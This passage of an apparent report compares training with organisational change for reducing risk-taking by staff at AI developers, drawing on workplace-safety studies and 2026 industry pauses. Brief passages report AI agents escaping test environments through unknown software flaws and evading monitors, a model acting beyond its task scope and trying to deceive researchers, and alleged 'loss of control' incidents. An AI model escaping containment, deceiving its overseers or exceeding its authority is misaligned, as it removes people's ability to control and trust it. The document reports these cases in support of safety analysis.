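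Injuries in shops and factories are very different from badly isolated tests, and the study didn't measure whether anyone knew about the danger beforehand. But it has become more relevant since Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, because the company now has analysts' forecasts to meet. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in a first sale of shares, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027.

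Investors' attention can also make companies safer. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found lower injury rates at companies with more analyst coverage. Those companies were also more likely to put safety clauses in their chief executives' contracts and invested more in safety. The published version adds that the link was stronger at companies with weak internal governance, as one would expect if analysts did some of the checking that boards neglected.

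These results are also correlations, although the researchers used methods meant to rule out other explanations. The results needn't contradict Caskey and Ozel's, because managers followed by 20 analysts instead of five may be more careful in general but still cut corners in a quarter when profits are a cent short. For an AI developer, this suggests giving investors something besides profit to watch. If a company published how many tests it had run with weak isolation, analysts would at least have a reason to ask about them.

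### Bankers and coin tosses

An experiment with bankers tested whether workplace culture can change behaviour when the pay on offer stays the same. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal randomly divided 128 employees of a large international bank into two groups. They asked one group about their jobs, such as how long they had worked in banking, and the other about their leisure. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, knowing which side would pay. They could earn up to $200, and nobody could catch an individual who lied.

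The bankers who had been thinking about their jobs reported winning 58.2% of their coin tosses, compared with 51.6% in the other group, according to Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*. Honest reports would average 50%. If the bankers lied only to claim wins, the first group lied about roughly one losing toss in six, and the second about one in 30.

Both groups had the same kind of people and the same money to gain, so the difference probably came from what the questions had brought to mind. The researchers ran a similar test on 133 people from other industries, and thinking about work did not make them less honest. The University of Zurich cautioned in its summary of the study that the results did not show that bankers are dishonest people or that the whole industry has a bad culture.

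Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, questioned even the narrower conclusion, arguing that the same data allow another interpretation. Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo raised a larger problem in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019), for which they repeated the task with 1,282 people in five populations. These included 148 bankers in the Middle East and 620 in the Asia-Pacific region. Some bankers lied, but thinking about work did not significantly increase lying in either region. With 620 people, a gap as large as the original one would have been hard to miss.

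The first result may still be right about the first bank. Rahwan and her colleagues found that the public's expectations of bankers differ between countries, so the culture may differ too. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* reports that they approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and that only two commercial banks agreed to take part. Banks that expected embarrassing results had good reason to refuse. A similar study at AI developers will face the same difficulty, because the companies that let researchers in are likely to be the ones with the least to hide.

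Cohn and his colleagues recommended closer scrutiny of bonuses. They also mentioned a proposal for bankers to swear a professional oath, but noted that nobody had tested whether an oath works. Their experiment can't show whether different bonuses would help, because it varied what people were thinking about without varying the money. It also measured lying about coin tosses, which is different from accepting a danger to others. This experiment on culture has a disputed result, while the studies of earnings pressure and analysts report correlations from real workplaces, and none of this research changed people's pay to test whether they would take fewer risks.

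### Equity and silence at OpenAI

Until May 2024, other people leaving OpenAI had to choose, as Daniel Kokotajlo did, between signing the non-disparagement promise and risking equity they had already earned. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but the threat alone could keep people quiet.

After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It removed the clause from its standard exit paperwork and released former employees from their promises, unless the company had made the same promise in return.

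The change removed a penalty for speaking after leaving. It did much less for current staff, who can lose unvested shares if they lose their jobs. A stock market listing may make this pressure more noticeable, since staff can check daily how a delay has affected their savings. A developer could ease the pressure by promising that anyone it dismisses within a year of raising a safety concern keeps the shares due to vest in that year, unless an outside lawyer finds serious misconduct. This would cost nothing in most years, and it would reduce the expected loss for anyone considering raising a concern.

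### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages the risks of more capable models. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

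The company made its rivals' progress one of the conditions for stopping, which is fairly direct evidence of pressure from them. A reasonable defence of this condition is that if a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the less careful ones will build the most advanced models. A pledge that a company would break under pressure may also be worse than none, since outsiders rely on it.

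The old pledge, though, helped staff in the same way as an error budget, because an engineer who wanted a pause could point to it. Under the new version, she also has to win an argument about how far ahead the company is, and she probably knows less about that than the executives who want to continue.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped some of their work during the year anyway. The table shows what they stopped and what went on.

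| When | What stopped | What continued or followed |
|---|---|---|
| August | Part of OpenAI's training of its most advanced models | GPT-6 Astra came out in early September |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's training and internal use of its most advanced models | GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out in the same period |
| Late September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
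| November to at least January | The first stage of training for Anthropic's next flagship model | Smaller-scale internal research continued |

OpenAI paused in August after the Hugging Face incident and moved resources to safety work (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). By September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no AI company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

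During the 11-day pause in September, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* also quotes the company as saying that it found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is the company's own account, and METR and Redwood Research, which had separately found weaknesses in its monitoring, said they had not verified its fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Even so, the pause exposed real faults, which is a good argument for scheduling similar pauses before an incident occurs.

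Whether a pause relieves pressure on staff depends on whether their deadlines move too. If a team has 60 days of work before a launch and loses 11 to a pause, it has to work about 22% faster afterwards to keep the same date. OpenAI was releasing models at "breakneck speed" that September, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), and it released two during the training pause. The people preparing those releases may not have felt any less pressure.

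OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved it after the model acted beyond the scope of its tasks and tried to deceive researchers in internal tests. It released a successor nearly two months after scrapping Astra. OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic for business customers, so the decision was probably expensive, and it showed staff more about the company's priorities than a memo would. However, it is weaker evidence about safety than it looks, because business customers don't want an agent that exceeds its authority either, which gave OpenAI commercial reasons to improve the model first. A harder test would be whether OpenAI holds back a model that customers would like but that endangers other people.

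Anthropic's delay in November comes closer to passing this test. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company had decided to require a higher standard of safety before training its next generation of models. He also said he would extend the delay if progress on security was unsatisfactory by January. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Moving people matters more for staff conduct than moving the date, because a test team with twice as many engineers might have time for the closed setup.

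None of this shows that individuals took fewer risks, and the companies haven't published anything that would. The pauses do make it less plausible that staff take risks because they don't appreciate the danger. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, reports that in late November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. "Many" could mean 50 people or 2,000, but employees who believe this don't need training to learn that the models are dangerous.

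### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the statement, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing it. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

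The signatories are useful witnesses because they work under the pressure they describe. But they chose to sign, so they can't represent colleagues who are content with the pace. It is also more comfortable to blame competition than to blame one's employer or oneself. The letter is therefore good evidence that concern is widespread among staff, but weaker evidence about its cause.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. In a two-company version, each company chooses whether to slow down or race. The table gives the first company's score for each combination of choices. Higher scores are better, and the second company's scores mirror the first's.

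| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 3 | 1 |
| **Company races** | 4 | 2 |

If two rival companies must each choose whether to race or slow down, each one's score depends on the other's choice. If one slows, the other gets 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing. If one races, the other gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better either way, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed. If a law took two points from any company that raced, racing would score 2 when the other company slowed and 0 when it raced, while slowing would still score 3 and 1. Both companies would then slow down out of self-interest.

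The game also shows why the signatories asked for tools before asking for a slowdown. A penalty for racing works only if somebody can tell who is racing, and that is hard because training takes place inside private data centres.

Real companies have more choices than the two in the table. They can slow down a little, watch what rivals do, and adjust. They may also lose customers if racing causes an accident. Huamani and Chan (2026) noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked. Anthropic and OpenAI both did so for weeks at a time, so the claim that no company can slow down alone is too strong, though it is more plausible for a delay of six months.

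### Limits that apply to everyone

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September, even if it reduced growth somewhat. Martin wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that their competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. Congress had passed no new law on a slowdown by the end of November. Amodei proposed several legal requirements, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Because every company would have to wait, none would fall behind by doing so, and staff would have two or three months for tests and nothing to gain by cutting them short.

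David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that small developers, unlike big ones, can't absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments. Those costs are real, and Anthropic had gone public 11 days before Amodei published his proposals. Safety advocates answer that small models also carry risks, especially those anyone can download and modify. Lawmakers could partly address Sacks's objection by applying the waiting period only to the largest training runs.

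The US government had already delayed individual models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. Delays like these affect one company at a time and may even add to the pressure on its staff, who have to catch up with rivals once the restriction ends.

### When speed makes systems safer

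Delaying a release can leave users less safe. OpenAI's agents found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers had corrected the underlying fault in the source code in February, before anyone knew that attackers could exploit it, but they didn't release a new version at the time. Users therefore kept the flawed version for months after the correction, when a faster release would have protected them.

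Releasing models early can also reveal problems that internal tests miss, which is the main argument for the trial and error that David Robinson criticised. Customers complain quickly when a model deletes their files or ignores their instructions, and a developer that wants to keep its customers has to respond. Faults may also be easier to trace when a company releases small changes frequently than when it changes everything once a year.

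This works best for harms that customers notice, can trace to the model, and can survive. It works badly for rare disasters and for harms that fall on other people. Hugging Face was attacked during an internal test, before any customer could have complained about the model. So a developer has good reason to hurry a security fix, but little reason to hurry testing a model that might break into other people's systems. Managers who reward speed on all work encourage staff to hurry both.

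Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, suggested to Huamani and Chan that AI companies judge success as airlines do, by whether they run on time and have gone as long as anyone can remember without a crash. An airline that neglected either would lose passengers. An AI developer could do the same by counting a launch as on time only if its safety checks were complete, so that nobody could improve one measure at the expense of the other.

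### What one company can change by itself

A company can't stop its rivals from releasing models, but it can decide how much of the resulting pressure to pass on to its engineers. Most of these choices are about delays of a few days. Chloe needed two days, and a company that can delay its next flagship model by six weeks can also move a launch from Friday to Tuesday.

The developer could start with a rule for changing launch dates. When Marcus brings a launch forward, the head of testing would list in writing which tests the new timetable drops or shortens, and the executive who approves the date would sign the list. This would take perhaps an hour. It would also have put the choice to someone senior on the Monday the date moved, instead of leaving it to Chloe on Thursday.

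The company could also build slack into the timetable. If a closed test usually takes four days but about one in five takes six, a four-day plan will put someone in Chloe's position whenever a test overruns. Allowing six days adds two days to the schedule for each test and prevents most of those cases. Managers will be tempted to fill the spare days with more features, so the test team should control how those days are used.

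These changes will hold only while the company loses little by waiting. If a rival's release is drawing away customers every week, executives will sign any list of missing tests they are given, and the board will be able to see from the signatures how often that happens.

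## Comparing the two approaches directly

A company that can't afford every remedy has to choose between training its engineers and changing how they make decisions. Studies of a single remedy don't show which works better, because they usually compare that remedy with carrying on as before. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) is one of the broadest comparisons of different kinds of remedy. It analyses 100 studies from searches up to July 2015, covering 120 interventions, mostly in health care, manufacturing, farming, transport and construction.

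They found strong evidence that interventions aimed at groups or organisations work better than those aimed at individuals. But much of the advantage comes from safer equipment, which changes neither what people know nor how they make decisions, so the finding doesn't directly show whether organisational change reduces risk-taking more than training does.

### What the review found

The table gives the reviewers' main ratings. Most of the studies counted injuries, and a minority measured unsafe behaviour instead.

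| Kind of intervention | Effect | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| One-way teaching | None within a year | Limited |
| Group discussions and counselling | None within a year, strong after one to three years | Limited |
| Skills training | None within a year, moderate after one to three years | Limited |
| Individual feedback or coaching | None to little within a year | Moderate |
| Several individual measures together | None within a year | Moderate |
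| Work with leaders on safety climate | Little to moderate within a year | Limited |
| Group goals and feedback | None within a year | Limited |
| Economic incentives | Little to moderate after one to three years | Limited |
| Enforcement of safety law | None to little after one to three years | Moderate |
| Engineering controls | Moderate to strong within a year | Strong |
| Several organisational measures together | Strong after one to three years | Moderate |
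| Individual and organisational measures together | None to moderate within a year | Moderate |

"Strong" certainty required at least three high-quality studies with consistent results, while "limited" certainty required only one high-quality study. The reviewers rated the evidence for 50 of the 120 interventions as low-quality, and only 20 of the interventions were tested in randomised trials.

Teaching may still help, despite its rating of no effect with limited certainty. The reviewers mostly reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of an accident with and without the intervention. A value of 1 means no difference, and 0.5 means that the intervention halved the odds. For one-way teaching, the pooled odds ratio was 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.46, so the true effect could be anything from a 44% cut in the odds to a 46% rise. However, a trial among about 4,000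 American postal workers combined classes, practice and individual coaching to prevent back injuries, and its odds ratio of 1.11 (0.90 to 1.37) makes a large benefit unlikely.

The review includes nothing published since 2015, and two newer reviews are narrower. *Systematic Review of Workplace Interventions to Support Young Workers' Safety, Work Environment and Health* found only three studies of safety, too few to support a conclusion. *Occupational health and safety regulatory interventions to improve the work environment* (Bondebjerg, Filges and colleagues, 2023) maps which questions about safety regulation researchers have studied, but doesn't rank the interventions by effectiveness.

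### How much depends on equipment

Engineering controls remove a hazard or put a barrier between it and people. In West Virginia, logging companies that replaced chainsaws with tree-cutting machines had an odds ratio for injuries of 0.27. Another initiative for the state's loggers offered site visits, incentives and eight hours of training for company representatives, but no new machinery. Its odds ratio was 1.00.

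Safer equipment worked best when staff couldn't choose the dangerous version. Two hospital studies in the review found that needle injuries fell by 80% and 51% after hospitals gave staff safer devices and took the old ones away. At a Texas hospital where staff could still get the old devices, injuries fell by 22%. The hospitals and equipment differed, so other things may explain part of the gap, but Dyreborg and colleagues found the same pattern across engineering controls.

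The equivalent at an AI developer would be a test tool with no open setup. It would stop both Chloe, who knew her connection was open, and Anna, who didn't. A developer should look for such fixes before paying for a course or a new committee. However, people would still have to decide whether a late, ambiguous test result justifies delaying a launch.

The case for organisational change is much weaker without engineering controls. The review includes only four studies of work with leaders, two of economic incentives and two of administrative rules. In the study closest to changing who takes part in decisions, a team that included employees was set up to identify risks to hospital cleaners and recommend changes. Injuries fell sharply (odds ratio 0.35), but the reviewers rated the study as low quality, and the team may well have recommended new equipment.

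A Norwegian metalworking company made eye protection compulsory and dismissed anyone who ignored two warnings. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and the improvement was still there ten years later. The rule gave workers more to lose by taking a risk, but without a comparison group it's hard to say how much of the fall it caused. A similar rule may be harder to enforce at an AI developer, because missing goggles are much easier to spot than a doubt someone doesn't raise in a launch review.

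### Training, discussions and bonuses in one company

Comparing remedies within one workforce avoids some of these problems. The Swedish telephone company Televerket did this with its drivers, in five groups of about 900:

- The training group spent nearly eight hours practising manoeuvres, recovering from skids and driving in real traffic while commenting on it.
- The discussion group met three times for about an hour, in groups of 8 to 15, to talk about road safety problems and what to do about them. Drivers from the same unit led the meetings, and the company agreed to follow up their suggestions.
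- The campaign group watched films and received leaflets about hazards such as driving in the dark.
- The bonus group started with 200 kronor per vehicle and lost 100 or 200 for each accident its drivers caused. Each unit spent what was left on something shared, such as a party.
- The control group received none of these.

*Company car drivers* (Gregersen, 1999) reports that the accident rate fell by 55.8% with discussions, 39.7% with training and 23.5% with bonuses, and did not change significantly with the campaign or in the control group. *Road safety improvement in large companies* (1996), which covers two years of follow-up, reports that only discussions and training did better than the control group. When Dyreborg and colleagues recalculated the results, bonuses also did better than the control group.

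Training therefore did better than changing what the company rewarded. But the bonus was small, and colleagues who shared it had a reason to discourage one another from reporting accidents. *Trafiksäkerhetsåtgärder i Televerket* also explains that the company matched the groups on past accidents and other characteristics instead of assigning drivers at random. The confidence intervals for training, discussions and bonuses overlap, so the order of the three is uncertain.

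Whether the experiment favours training or organisational change depends largely on how one classifies the discussions. Dyreborg and colleagues counted them as an attempt to change individual attitudes. But the drivers also proposed changes that management had agreed to follow up, which gave the drivers a part in the company's decisions. Training ranked first and second if the discussions count as training, but organisational change ranked first if they count as an organisational intervention. The discussions also took less than half as much time as the driving course.

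Other direct comparisons in the review are no more decisive. Banco and colleagues gave some young, inexperienced workers a 15-minute lesson on using box cutters and others a safer cutter. The odds ratios were 0.91 for the lesson and 0.51 for the new cutter. In hospitals, van der Molen and colleagues found odds ratios of 0.45 for a one-hour presentation with discussion and 0.72 for safer needles. The safer equipment had the lower odds ratio in the first study but not in the second, and none of the four results was statistically significant.

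Lipscomb and colleagues followed house builders for four years as nail guns with a safer trigger became more common and more workers received training. Injuries per hour of use fell by 43%. In each year, the safer trigger reduced injuries across the workforce more than training did. As with the loggers, this favours better equipment but doesn't show whether changing how people make decisions would have reduced injuries more than training them.

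### Feedback to supervisors

The pressures in Dov Zohar's experiments were closer to those on an engineer with a deadline. Supervisors received feedback on how they dealt with safety in conversations with their workers. The workers might then notice that their boss now cared about more than speed, even if they learned nothing new about the hazards.

In the 2002 experiment, Zohar used a near-random method to divide 36 supervisors at an industrial plant, and their roughly 380 workers, into two groups. He counted minor injuries that were caused by unsafe behaviour and serious enough to justify a visit to the infirmary. The odds ratio was 0.25 (0.11 to 0.58), and both safe behaviour and safety climate scores improved. This is a large effect on an outcome closely tied to conduct, but the follow-up was short, and with only 18 supervisors in each group, a few unusually careful or careless ones could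 have influenced the result. Injury counts also don't measure how often workers knowingly took risks.

A later four-month study by Zohar and Gil Luria also found more conversations about safety, better climate scores and safer behaviour. Kines and colleagues had less success. They gave construction foremen feedback on how they talked to workers about safety, every two weeks for 26 weeks. Only one aspect of safety climate improved, and only in one of the two groups that received feedback. In another trial, Kines and colleagues held meetings with workers and coached leaders at six metalworking sites. Six of the eight measures of how workers saw safety rose, but seven rose at the comparison sites.

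Construction crews change often, which may make a new habit harder to keep. Zohar's plant may also have been unusually receptive. Dyreborg and colleagues concluded that, together, the studies provide limited evidence of a small to moderate effect, which seems fair.

At an AI developer, an assistant could ask engineers each week what their manager had talked to them about. Chloe's manager might learn that he had mentioned Friday's launch in eleven of his last twelve conversations and the closed setup in one. He might not have realised this, and his own manager could ask him about it. The feedback would teach him something, but it is meant to change what his team believes he will reward.

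### Why knowledge can matter even if courses don't

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled studies of how safety relates to workers' personal characteristics and their situation. Safe behaviour was most strongly related to safety knowledge and motivation, closely followed by safety climate. Accidents and injuries were most strongly related to the group's safety climate.

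Safety knowledge correlates with safe behaviour, but this may be partly because careful people learn more about safety. If so, training careless colleagues would achieve less than the correlation suggests. Christian and colleagues also tested a model in which climate and training both affect behaviour by changing knowledge and motivation. They expected causes nearer to the behaviour to correlate more strongly with it generally. A high correlation for knowledge therefore doesn't show that a company should buy courses instead of improving its climate.

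The model also suggests that the two approaches suit different behaviour. Christian and colleagues cite earlier research in which knowledge was more closely related to following compulsory procedures, and motivation to voluntary acts. Using the required test setup is compulsory, while raising an unprompted doubt is voluntary. If the same pattern holds at AI developers, training would do more to improve how engineers set up tests than to get them to speak up in reviews.

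### Why effect sizes from different studies can't be ranked

It is tempting to put every result on one scale and choose the highest. A standard formula converts an odds ratio (OR) into an approximate *d*:

*d* = −ln(OR) × √3 / π

(The minus sign makes a reduction in accidents a positive number.) Zohar's odds ratio of 0.25 for feedback to supervisors becomes a *d* of 0.76, and the odds ratio of 0.60 for driver training at Televerket becomes 0.28. The older observer in the driving game had an effect of 0.41 compared with three peers, and the experiments that strengthened people's intentions changed behaviour by 0.36. On this measure, feedback to supervisors ranks first by a wide margin and driver training ranks last.

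The ranking means very little, because the numbers measure different things. Running a yellow light in a game takes only a choice, while an injury usually takes a risky choice and some bad luck. The measured effect of a single intervention can also depend heavily on which outcome is counted. When hospitals introduced safer containers for used needles, the odds of injuries involving containers fell by 82%, but the odds of sharps injuries of all kinds fell by only 15%. Engineering studies often count only the injuries that the equipment is meant to prevent, whereas general safety courses have to reduce injuries of every kind.

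The comparison groups differ too. Most controlled studies in the review compared the intervention with usual practice, which often already included some training. Where it did, the studies measured the benefit of extra training, and a small benefit doesn't show that the existing training was unnecessary.

Injury records can also mislead because many injuries go unreported. *Safety Climate and Injuries* cites an American government audit which suggested that employees fail to report up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, for reasons such as fear of discipline or losing a reward. If injuries at a factory fall from 90 to 60 a year while the share that staff report rises from a third to half, the records show 30 in both years and hide the improvement. A bonus for having no accidents can discourage reporting, so that recorded injuries fall even when actual injuries don't.

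Populations and costs also vary. Because *d* depends on how much people vary, the same value may mean a smaller change among students of similar age than in a mixed workforce. A tree-cutting machine costs far more than a 15-minute lesson. Journals may also be more willing to publish striking results than disappointing ones, which would make little-studied interventions look better than they are. Dyreborg and colleagues could not assess this bias for most kinds of intervention.

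### An example with 400 decisions

A company can compare the two approaches more usefully by estimating what each would do to the same decisions. Suppose its staff make 400 safety decisions a year. An unsafe shortcut is available in 30% of them, and staff knowingly take it 20% of the time:

400 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 24 risky choices

The company could run a course that makes staff a quarter less likely to take a shortcut, or it could require approval from someone with no stake in the launch, which blocks half the shortcuts.

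| | Shortcuts available | Share taken | Risky choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 120 | 20% | 24 |
| Training | 120 | 15% | 18 |
| Approval rule | 60 | 20% | 12 |
| Both | 60 | 15% | 9 |

The approval rule prevents more risky choices in this example only because it is assumed to remove half the shortcuts, while training is assumed to cut their use by a quarter. Training would prevent more if it cut their use by more than half, or if the rule removed less than a quarter of them. Training would also do better than an organisational change if risky choices fell by the same percentages as accidents did at Televerket, where the reductions would leave about 14 risky choices after training and about 18 after a shared bonus.

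The rule's effect depends on which shortcuts it removes. Suppose staff take 60 of the 120 shortcuts 35% of the time and the other 60 only 5% of the time, which still makes 24 risky choices (21 + 3). Removing the more popular half leaves 3 risky choices, while removing the other half leaves 21, which is more than training leaves.

Staff may also respond to the rule by taking the remaining shortcuts more often. If they take them more than 30% of the time instead of 20%, more than 18 risky choices remain and training is again the better option. This could happen if the rule slows everyone down but the launch date stays the same.

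Cost can affect which approach a company chooses, even when the rule prevents more risky choices than the course. If the course costs $30,000 and prevents six risky choices, while the rule costs $120,000 in staff time and prevents 12, the course costs $5,000 per risky choice prevented and the rule costs $10,000. A company worried about a catastrophic test may still prefer the rule because it leaves fewer risky choices. Doing both prevents fewer risky choices than the separate figures suggest, because the course prevents six by itself but only three more once the rule is in place.

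### How close the evidence comes to AI staff

The next table lists the most informative study of each main intervention, including those from earlier sections. The last column matters as much as the effect size.

| Intervention | Study design | Outcome | Effect | Distance from AI staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing lessons | Random assignment of 19,789 health-care employees | Clicks on fake emails | Odds 9.5% lower | Computer work, but mostly mistakes |
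| Code of ethics | Random assignment of 168 software students and developers | Answers about imagined dilemmas | No significant difference | Similar people, no real decisions |
| Driver training | Matched groups of about 900 | Accident rate | 40% lower | Practical skill, physical danger |
| Group discussions | Matched groups of about 900 | Accident rate | 56% lower | Same drivers, but a method that offices could copy |
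| Shared bonus | Matched groups of about 900 | Accident rate | 24% lower | Same drivers, much smaller sums |
| Feedback to supervisors | Near-random assignment, 36 supervisors | Minor injuries | Odds 75% lower | Factory work, but a similar conflict with speed |
| Older observer | Partly random, in separate phases | Yellow lights run in a game | 10 points lower than with three peers | Knowing risks, but young men and no real danger |
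| Team course with briefings | Matched hospitals | Deaths after surgery | 18% fall, against 7% elsewhere | Skilled teams, several changes at once |
| Random inspections | Random selection of firms | Injuries | 9.4% lower | Small firms, inspectors with legal powers |
| Safer equipment | Pooled non-random comparisons | Injuries | Odds 72% lower | Physical hazards, mostly needles and blades |
| Embedded evaluators | No controlled study | Not measured | Unknown | Exactly the right setting |

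The studies that measured the most serious outcomes took place in hospitals and dangerous workplaces, but only the driving-game study recorded choices between a known risk and a safer option. There is no estimate of the effect of embedded evaluators, the change AI companies have promoted most, so it can't be compared with the effects of other measures.

### How each approach can fail without the other

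An organisational change can fail if staff don't understand or accept it. Schoenfisch and colleagues studied a policy that asked hospital staff to use mobile lifts instead of lifting patients themselves. Few staff used the lifts, and at one of the two sites the odds of injury barely changed (odds ratio 1.01). Recorded injuries fell at the other site, but this looked more like a fall in reporting, because the policy charged each unit for its own injuries. An AI developer could have the same problem if it requires approval for open connections without explaining why they are dangerous, because engineers who see the rule as paperwork will describe their tests in whatever words get them approved.

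This is a good argument for explaining the change, but a weaker one for running a separate course. Dyreborg and colleagues treat instructions for new equipment as part of the equipment, since neither would make much sense alone. A company could likewise treat a ten-minute explanation of its approval rule as part of the rule.

Training has the reverse problem, because people may learn what is safe but not be allowed to do it. On a large bridge and tunnel project, most workers knew about a safety campaign that included feedback and prizes, but only 10% said they had changed how they worked. Injuries fell by about 25% anyway, perhaps for other reasons. Dyreborg and colleagues caution that their results don't make training unnecessary, but they consider it ineffective "in the absence of other efforts".

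In the discussions at Televerket, drivers talked through the dangers with colleagues who did the same job, and the company had agreed in advance to follow up their proposals. An AI developer could similarly end each safety course by having the engineers write a short list of changes they want and naming a manager who has to answer it within two weeks.

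## Testing an intervention inside an AI developer

An AI developer could test a remedy on its own staff instead of relying on studies of factories and driving games. It could give the remedy to some teams and not to others, then count how often each group skips a safety check. No AI developer seems to have run or announced such a trial by the end of November 2026, although the larger ones already keep many of the records it would need.

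### What developers measure now

Anthropic has shown that a developer can study its own staff and publish the results. According to Inc. Russia, it surveyed employees in April 2026 and later released figures on how their work had changed over a year. Time in meetings per employee had risen by 20%, and 27% of respondents said Claude had made them more productive. One respondent described constant pressure to work fast and to use Claude for everything. The figures Inc. Russia lists concern code, contracts and sales, so they don't show whether that pressure led anyone to skip a check.

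OpenAI's four outside assessors study its models and safeguards, not how its staff make decisions.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to promote a healthy risk culture. The Georgetown University think tank CSET gives examples such as reminding employees of the whistleblower policy and letting them challenge decisions about serious risks. A company can take these steps without finding out whether its engineers skip fewer checks than before.

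Outside graders have the same difficulty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI's framework 50% for risk culture and praised it for mentioning staff surveys. But the survey asks employees to predict developments in AI, such as benchmark results. According to the review, adding training would also help to raise the score, so a company could score higher by adding a course that doesn't change how its staff behave.

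### Choosing something to count

Serious incidents are too rare to be a useful outcome measure. If one test in 1,000 led to an incident and a remedy halved that rate, a trial would need about 47,000 tests in each group to detect the difference reliably.

Some companies may have more incidents than that. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But one faulty setup can cause several incidents, and whether a model uses an open connection depends partly on which model it is, and the models change every few months.

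Staff make risky decisions far more often than they cause incidents. A trial could count four things:

- **Required checks skipped:** the share of tests that start before a required check is complete. Timestamps record this without anyone having to fill in a form.
- **Alerts left open:** the share of alerts that nobody has investigated within, say, four hours.
- **Exceptions granted:** the number of times managers waive a rule, per 100 tests. A low number may mean that engineers follow the rule, or that they have stopped asking.
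- **Concerns recorded before launch:** the number of written doubts per launch. This is hard to interpret, because a rise can mean more danger or more honesty.

The company should choose one of these as its main outcome in advance. If it tests all four, and each has a 5% chance of showing a difference when nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%, assuming the outcomes are independent. The number of skipped checks is probably the best choice, because skipped checks are fairly common and fewer is usually better.

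A quiz would be a poor substitute. *The effects of industry risk level on safety training outcomes*, a meta-analysis of 100 samples, found that safety training raised knowledge by a *d* of 0.87 but safety participation by only 0.25. (Participation means voluntary acts, such as suggesting improvements.)

### Fixing the definition and the assessor

"Skipped" needs an exact definition before the trial starts. The company might count a check as skipped if the test begins before someone has tried to reach the internet from inside the environment and recorded the result. It then has to decide how to count a check that finishes ten minutes late, or one that a manager has waived. It should put these decisions in a dated document and give a copy to someone outside the company. Otherwise, a manager who wants the new procedure to succeed could decide in the fourth month that waived checks don't count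 as skipped.

A count of skipped checks includes mistakes like Anna's as well as risks taken knowingly, like Chloe's, so a course that prevented only mistakes like Anna's would still reduce the total. An assessor could randomly select 50 skipped checks from each group and use messages and tickets from the time to judge whether the engineer knew about the danger. This sample is too small for the main result, but it is the closest the trial comes to measuring risk-taking.

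The assessor should have no stake in either remedy and should see the records with team and group names removed. An outside evaluator could do this if the company has guarded against the evaluator growing too close to its staff. Having two people score the same 50 old cases before the trial would help test the definition. If they disagree about 15 of them, the definition needs more work.

Farid, the company's evaluator, will sometimes find an ongoing danger. If he sees an open connection in a team that has received no remedy, he has to warn somebody at once. The decision still counts as a skipped check, because the engineer made it before the warning.

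### Assigning the teams

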